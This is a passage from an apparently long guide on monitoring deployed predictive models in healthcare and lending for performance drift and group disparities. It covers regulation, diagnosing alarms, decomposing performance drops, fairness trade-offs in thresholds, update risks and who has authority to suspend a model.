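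The Commission was due to set a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The amendment also adopted the Commission's 2025 proposal to widen the permission to use sensitive data for bias testing. Organisations that only use a system may now use sensitive data this way too, under strict conditions.

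Most of the requirements that providers would monitor do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempted most high-risk systems already in use when its rules began to apply, unless their design later changed significantly. That exemption favours models that an organisation deploys and then leaves unchanged, which are the ones that most need monitoring for drift.

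A bank may build the required monitoring of a credit-scoring model into the procedures it already has under financial law. This avoids duplicate work, but procedures designed to track loan losses may not report figures by group, in which case the bank would have to add them.

### Medical devices

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the European Union and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use in 2026, and that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still relies heavily on reports of individual incidents. Such reports work better for a broken pump than for a model that misses 10% more cases in one group, because no single missed case shows that the rate has changed.

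The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to add reporting categories for the stability of an algorithm and for differences between its training data and current patients. It also suggested that the agency consider requiring measures from manufacturers that range from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance, depending on the device's risk. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. Such guidance usually describes FDA recommendations and does not bind manufacturers.

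ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. In *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) describes a nationwide system with public dashboards, based on 12 months of data from participating hospitals, and says that recruitment will run until March 2027. Schabacker described the project more modestly in November, saying that ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate devices and was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable or contract value. If the 12 months start only after recruitment ends, the first full year of data will not be ready before spring 2028.

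Neither account mentions a requirement to compare error rates between groups, although Schabacker noted that the performance of medical technologies can vary with skin colour. A project of this kind could make that comparison sooner than a single hospital could. Ten hospitals like the one in the example would together record 400 group members with the outcome each month. If a fault in a shared model lowered the group's true positive rate by five percentage points at all ten, they could collect enough cases to detect it in less than two months, instead of 16.

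## What to do after an alarm

An alarm means that a figure has crossed a limit, and the right response could range from converting a unit of measurement to switching the model off. A wrong first guess can make things worse, for example if the team retrains the model on faulty data and builds the fault into it. The safest order is to confirm the alarm, check for a data fault, find where the change happened, identify the type of change, estimate the harm and then choose a response. If the harm could be serious, the team should also take a temporary precaution on the first day, such as having a nurse review patients in the affected group whom the model did not flag.

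### Confirming the alarm

The data that set off an alarm tend to exaggerate the change, because alarms are most likely when chance pushes a figure in the same direction as the real change. The team should therefore estimate the size of the change from outcomes that arrive after the alarm, or from a sample that reviewers relabel without seeing the model's scores.

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a rule for deciding when to investigate a decline in a credit model's performance. Lenders often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. Wang resamples the old and new data many times to get a 95% interval for the percentage fall in this statistic. Suppose a lender tolerates a fall of up to 10%, and the statistic drops from 0.40 to 0.34, a fall of 15%. If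 the interval runs from 11% to 19%, the lender investigates. If it runs from 7% to 23%, the fall is real but may be within the limit, so Wang recommends only more frequent monitoring.

This rule works poorly for small groups, whose intervals often include both zero and the limit. Wang's decision table does not cover that case, and treating it as "no evidence of a fall" would dismiss most alarms about small groups. It is better to keep the alarm open, label more of the group's cases and read the individual errors. In the earlier hospital example, confirming a ten-point fall from new outcomes takes at least another 4.5 months. A precaution during that time is easy to justify because the model would miss about 18 more patients in the group.

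### Ruling out a data fault

The team can first check whether the model version or threshold has changed, and count missing values before the software fills them in. It can then run the fixed test cases and compare about 50 recent records with the source system. If the test cases get their usual scores but the records don't match the source, the fault is in the data feed, not the model.

Some faults can be found only by comparing how two systems define an input. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both the part of the fall due to changed inputs and the part due to changed outcomes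 given the same inputs. The researchers suspected that its definition had changed, and found that the two hospitals extracted it differently. After they corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant fall in any subgroup. The study compares two hospitals, but new records software at a single hospital could cause the same problem.

### Locating the change

Separate charts for each group, site and input often narrow the search for the cause quickly. A jump on a single date suggests a new system or policy, and a fall at only one site suggests a local cause. The charts should also show who the model is scoring, since the alarming rise in Vanderbilt's suicide-risk figures came mainly from wider use of the model.

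Any search through subgroups can produce chance findings. To limit these, Singh and colleagues first choose a minimum subgroup size and a minimum drop in performance, then search one part of the data and test the result on the rest. In simulations with 8,000 records from each population, their method detected a subgroup harmed by a change in the inputs in 94% of trials, but detected one harmed by a change in the outcomes for given inputs in only 56%. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that every group is unaffected.

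A diagram of the whole system makes it easier to trace a change to its source. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes maps that link events in the world to the data pipeline, the model and the decisions based on it. The team uses the map to look for the subsystem the change came from, then the component within it. If the team finds no internal fault, it considers whether something outside the system could explain the change.

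Suppose a company's records show a drop in user activity. If the users are now younger, the analyst can calculate how much activity the new age mix would produce if people of each age behaved as before. If the result matches the drop, the age mix is enough to explain it. If not, the analyst looks for another cause, such as a failed data job or a service outage. Some searches will fail because the map may leave out the real cause. The proposal includes a research agenda but no evaluation, so nobody yet knows whether the maps save enough time to justify maintaining them.

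### Dividing a fall in performance into causes

Once outcomes are available, a team can calculate how much of a drop in the model's performance comes from a change in the inputs and how much comes from a change in the outcomes for the same inputs. The table extends the earlier example of a hospital that begins to receive older patients.

| | Share of patients before | Share now | Error rate before | Error rate now |
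|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| 65 or over | 20% | 50% | 25% | 31% |
| All patients | 100% | 100% | 13% | 21.5% |

The overall error rate has risen by 8.5 points. With the new age mix and the old error rates, it would have been 17.5%, so the changed mix accounts for 4.5 points. The other 4 points come from higher error rates within the two age groups. In general, if $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the old and new shares of each kind of patient, and $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ are the old and new error rates, the rise is

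$$\sum_x \bigl(Q(x)-P(x)\bigr)\,r_P(x) \;+\; \sum_x Q(x)\,\bigl(r_Q(x)-r_P(x)\bigr)$$

The first sum is the part due to changed inputs, and the second is the part due to changed outcomes given inputs. The second sum is reliable only if the categories are detailed enough. For example, if patients over 65 are now mostly over 85, some of the rise within that age group is due to changed inputs.

The order of the calculation also affects the result. If the analyst changes the error rates first and the age mix second, the same 8.5 points divide into 5.7 for the mix and 2.8 for the error rates. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing the error rates on a shared population, which gives most weight to kinds of people common in both periods. In this example, their method attributes 5.2 points to the mix and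 3.3 to the error rates. It also leaves kinds of people who appear in only one period out of the error-rate comparison, because they have no error rate in the other period to compare with.

Cai and colleagues tested whether the division points to the right remedy, using census data and models that predict whether a person has a job.

- A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate for the general population. The division showed that the model was failing on kinds of people it had rarely seen, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.
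- When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, reweighting those data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.
- A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, largely because people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job. The researchers had deliberately left out education. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

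The researchers created these shifts and knew the answers, whereas a real team would have to guess that education was the missing input.

The analyst can test for a change in the base rate by repeating the same calculation with the outcome in place of the inputs. If error rates are unchanged both among people with the outcome and among people without it, the change in overall error comes entirely from the base rate. The two monitors in WATCH can give an earlier hint about the kind of change.

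Wang explains a fall in the performance of a lender's model in stages. The lender first sets aside products that it sold in only one of the two periods and adjusts for the changed mix of the others. If the remaining fall is within the limit, the investigation ends. Otherwise, the lender adjusts for changed inputs and attributes what is left to deterioration of the model. This prevents needless rebuilding, but explaining a fall does not stop it from harming customers. For example, if the model works badly for a new student loan, the lender could set that product aside, find that the model still works for the old products, and end the investigation without helping the students.

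To investigate a gap between groups, the team should do the calculation separately for each group. If error rates rise by six percentage points for both men and women, the gap stays the same, but the two groups may need different remedies if the men's rise comes from a new mix of patients and the women's from a new treatment.

### Estimating the gain from a repair

In all of these calculations, a data fault can look like a change in the population. Counterfactual model testing, which Leest and colleagues proposed in 2026, separates the two without new outcomes. Suppose 30% of current records are missing the patient's age, and the software fills in the average. The analyst deletes the age from 30% of the labelled reference records, fills it in the same way and runs the model on them. The analyst then estimates the model's current performance by reweighting these records to match the current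 population, using only inputs that the fault did not affect.

To estimate what a repair would achieve, the analyst repeats the test with the ages restored and everything else the same. The gain is

$$V(\text{current population, fault repaired}) - V(\text{current population, fault present})$$

where $V$ is the chosen performance measure and any other faults remain in both tests.

The researchers added artificial faults to real datasets. In their music-streaming example with missing data, the estimate of the F1 score was off by an average of 0.112 when they assumed no change, 0.099 when they only reweighted the inputs, and 0.068 when they used the combined method. But for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave the best estimate.

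The streaming example also shows why the largest fault isn't always the one to repair first. The researchers introduced five faults over twelve simulated weeks, and outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a failed link to user profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 9, correcting a change in currency units would have helped far more than any other repair. The method identified this, but a version that ignored changes in the population estimated that the repair would do slight harm. In week 12, restoring out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

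The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. Like other methods that work without outcomes, it cannot reproduce a change that the usable inputs do not reflect. The main experiments also assumed that the team had already identified the faults, which is often the hardest part. Because the tests use labelled records, a team could calculate the gain for each group and first repair the fault that most harms the worst-served group.

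### Choosing a response

The team should consider how many people the errors affect, how serious each error is, and whether it can be corrected later. For example, a late follow-up call matters less than a missed case of sepsis.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | Someone has found the fault | Past scores may also need correcting |
| Recalibrate the scores | The model still ranks people well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | One correction for everyone may not suit each group |
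| Change the threshold | The base rate or the capacity to act has changed | Fewer missed cases mean more false alarms, and the reverse |
| Retrain | Outcomes for given inputs have changed, and there are enough new outcomes | The new model may be worse for some groups |
| Return to an earlier version | The trouble began with an update | It does not help if the population has changed |
| Add human review | Errors are concentrated in cases that staff can recognise | Reviewers take time and have biases of their own |
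| Suspend the model | The harm is serious and there is no quick remedy | Something else has to make the decisions |

Teams should try simple changes before complex ones. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, note that medical data accumulate slowly, so recalibration often works well, while a model rebuilt from scratch can fit the noise in a small sample. However, recalibration doesn't reliably fix disparities between groups, as the veterans' surgical models showed.

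If the supplier of a commercial model bars the hospital from adjusting it, the hospital can still add reviews, report the problem to the supplier or stop using the model. A hospital that wants more options needs to negotiate them before signing the contract.

### What replaces a suspended model

Suspending a model can make things worse for the group it fails. Suppose the model used to find 80% of the group's 40 cases a month and now finds 65%, so it misses 14. Suspending it would raise the number missed to 20 if staff without the model would find only half of the cases, but lower it to 12 if they would find 70%.

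Few organisations know how well their staff would perform without the model, and this performance may differ between groups. Amsterdam found bias in its caseworkers' decisions as well as in its model. A hospital can estimate this performance from records made before the model was introduced or, better, from a silent trial. After a suspension, it can keep running the model in the background and compare the model's hidden flags with staff decisions for the same patients.

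For fraud checks, an agency could replace the model with random selection. Every claimant would then have the same chance of being checked, but the agency would investigate more innocent people for each error it found.

According to Davis and colleagues, it is an open question when a change in fairness should lead to pausing a model. The arithmetic above suggests that the decision should depend on how the model compares with its replacement, not with its own past performance.

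### Separate thresholds for different groups

Suppose a hospital offers a nurse's visit to any patient whose predicted risk of readmission is above 20%. The model flags 80% of the men who will return to hospital but only 66% of the women, because more of the women who return have moderate scores. If the hospital also raises the women's rate to 80% by lowering their threshold to 15%, a woman with a 17% risk will get a visit but a man with the same risk will not.

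*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes two legal principles that conflict here. Under the anti-classification principle, any difference in treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, is discrimination. Under the anti-subordination principle, the law should actively reduce inequality between groups, even if decision-makers have to consider group membership.

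The man with a 17% risk has a strong complaint, because he would have got the visit if he were a woman. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) frames this as a rule that the protected characteristic should have no direct effect on the decision. Breaking this rule is disparate treatment in American law and direct discrimination in European law. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) adds that forcing equal selection rates where groups truly differ, as age groups may in financial services, could harm the protected group and would most likely be unlawful under British law.

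Supporters of separate thresholds can reply that, under the single threshold, a third of the women who return to hospital get no help, compared with a fifth of the men. Nothing about the 20% figure makes that difference necessary. The same reasoning has led to proposals for bail decisions. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that some people have suggested different risk thresholds for defendants from different racial groups.

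Whether the lower threshold for women is fair depends largely on whether a score means the same risk in both groups. If women with a score of 15% have a 20% risk, the lower threshold treats men and women with equal risk equally. The man's moral complaint then largely disappears, although using sex explicitly may still be unlawful. If the scores are calibrated for both groups, the conflict is real, and more data will not resolve it. The hospital could avoid it by finding inputs that identify women's cases better, or by lowering the threshold to 15% for everyone and paying for more visits.

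US lending law moved further towards anti-classification in 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that ends its use of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the rule also restricts special credit programmes that target customers by race, sex or religion. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* objects that the rule severely weakens the bureau's fair-lending enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that the courts may not accept the bureau's reading of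 the law. A lender therefore faces less pressure from this regulator to close a gap caused by a neutral threshold, and more legal risk if it closes the gap by treating groups differently.

### Updates that help overall and harm a group

An update can improve a model's overall performance and still leave it performing badly for some people. Singh and colleagues took a model that predicts public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its overall AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730, but in one subgroup the retrained model's AUROC was only 0.418, worse than guessing. An update confined to the subgroup and inputs that their method had identified gave an AUROC of 0.748 overall and 0.664 in the subgroup where the retrained model did badly. That subgroup was small, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.246–0.592 for the retrained model and 0.468–0.836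 for the targeted update). The researchers had also picked it because the retrained model did badly there, which biases the comparison in favour of the targeted update.

*Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, by Motta, Li and colleagues, uses an invented example to show how retraining can build a new inequality into a model. After a shift, a loan model's accuracy was 91.5%, and it approved 36% of older applicants and 72% of younger ones. Retraining raised accuracy to 100%, but approvals fell to 25% for older applicants and rose to 79% for younger ones. The label was whether a lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid. After the shift, the rule that generated the labels penalised age directly, so the perfectly accurate model reproduced that penalty. A model adjusted to equalise approval rates nearly did so, but its accuracy was only 72%.

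*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on repeated updates. The researchers used four American datasets on type 1 diabetes, with about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20. Their model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of very high blood glucose. They split each dataset into six batches by date, kept each patient in a single batch and compared four ways of updating the model. The table gives averages for two of the four group comparisons.

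| Groups | Data used for retraining | AUROC | AUROC gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver's education | No retraining | 0.59 | 0.07 | 25 points |
| | Latest batch | 0.60 | 0.09 | 20 points |
| | Random sample of past data | 0.64 | 0.07 | 15 points |
| | All past data | 0.64 | 0.10 | 17 points |
| Sex | No retraining | 0.61 | 0.11 | 21 points |
| | Latest batch | 0.61 | 0.07 | 13 points |
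| | Random sample of past data | 0.64 | 0.07 | 17 points |
| | All past data | 0.65 | 0.08 | 16 points |

For the education groups, retraining on all past data raised the overall AUROC and widened the AUROC gap between groups, but narrowed the gap in true positive rates. A team would judge the update differently depending on which gap it monitored. The AUROC gap may have widened without any group becoming worse off. If the groups were about equally large and the same one always trailed, that group's AUROC would have risen from roughly 0.56 to 0.59.

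Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on only the latest batch consistently widened group differences, but in their table that strategy gave the smallest gap in true positive rates between the sexes. Each dataset had 99 to 181 participants and each batch only about 17 to 30, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The higher AUROC from using more past data is more convincing because it appears in all four group comparisons.

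Updates also flipped up to 7% of individual predictions between consecutive versions, without much effect on overall performance. The researchers also tried withholding predictions for unfamiliar cases and leaving those cases to clinicians. Among children from lower-income households, 8.4% had predictions withheld for more than a tenth of their weeks, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households. A hospital that adds this kind of human review should check which groups wait longer for a decision as a result.

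### Releasing an update and deciding who can stop it

The team should write down its release conditions before it sees the new model's results. For example, it might require that in every monitored group the true positive rate be at least 70% and no more than three percentage points below the old model's. It should set similar limits for false positives and calibration, and count how many people in each group would gain or lose a flag.

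Running both versions on the same patients makes small groups easier to assess. Suppose 200 people in a group had the outcome, and the new version catches 12 that the old one missed but misses 8 that the old one caught. Its true positive rate is two points higher, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 points lower to 6.4 points higher, so it meets the three-point condition. If the team had tested each version on a different 200 people, the margin of error would have been nearly eight points either way, too wide to tell whether the new version met the condition. If a group is too small even for a paired test, the team can release the update to part of the hospital first and review every missed case.

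A check after release is still necessary because test data can differ from live data. This check can take months for a small group. The old version should keep running in the background during that time so the team can compare the two versions and switch back within minutes.

Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. Feng and colleagues recommend a hospital unit of clinicians, statisticians and IT staff from across departments. They warn that a supplier who monitors its own product has a conflict of interest, although it can pool data from many hospitals. They expect hospitals to make local adjustments and suppliers to make larger updates. Each side can easily wait for the other to act, so the contract should state who must respond to an alarm and how quickly.

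The hospital should name one person who can stop the model, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Neither should need permission from the supplier or whoever bought the system. The written plan should specify what staff will use instead and list the conditions for stopping the model immediately, such as a confirmed breach of the minimum true positive rate in any group. Any nurse or caseworker should be able to request a stop under the plan, since users may notice a failure before the monitor detects it. A different person should approve the restart, after checking the results for each group, and tell users what has changed.
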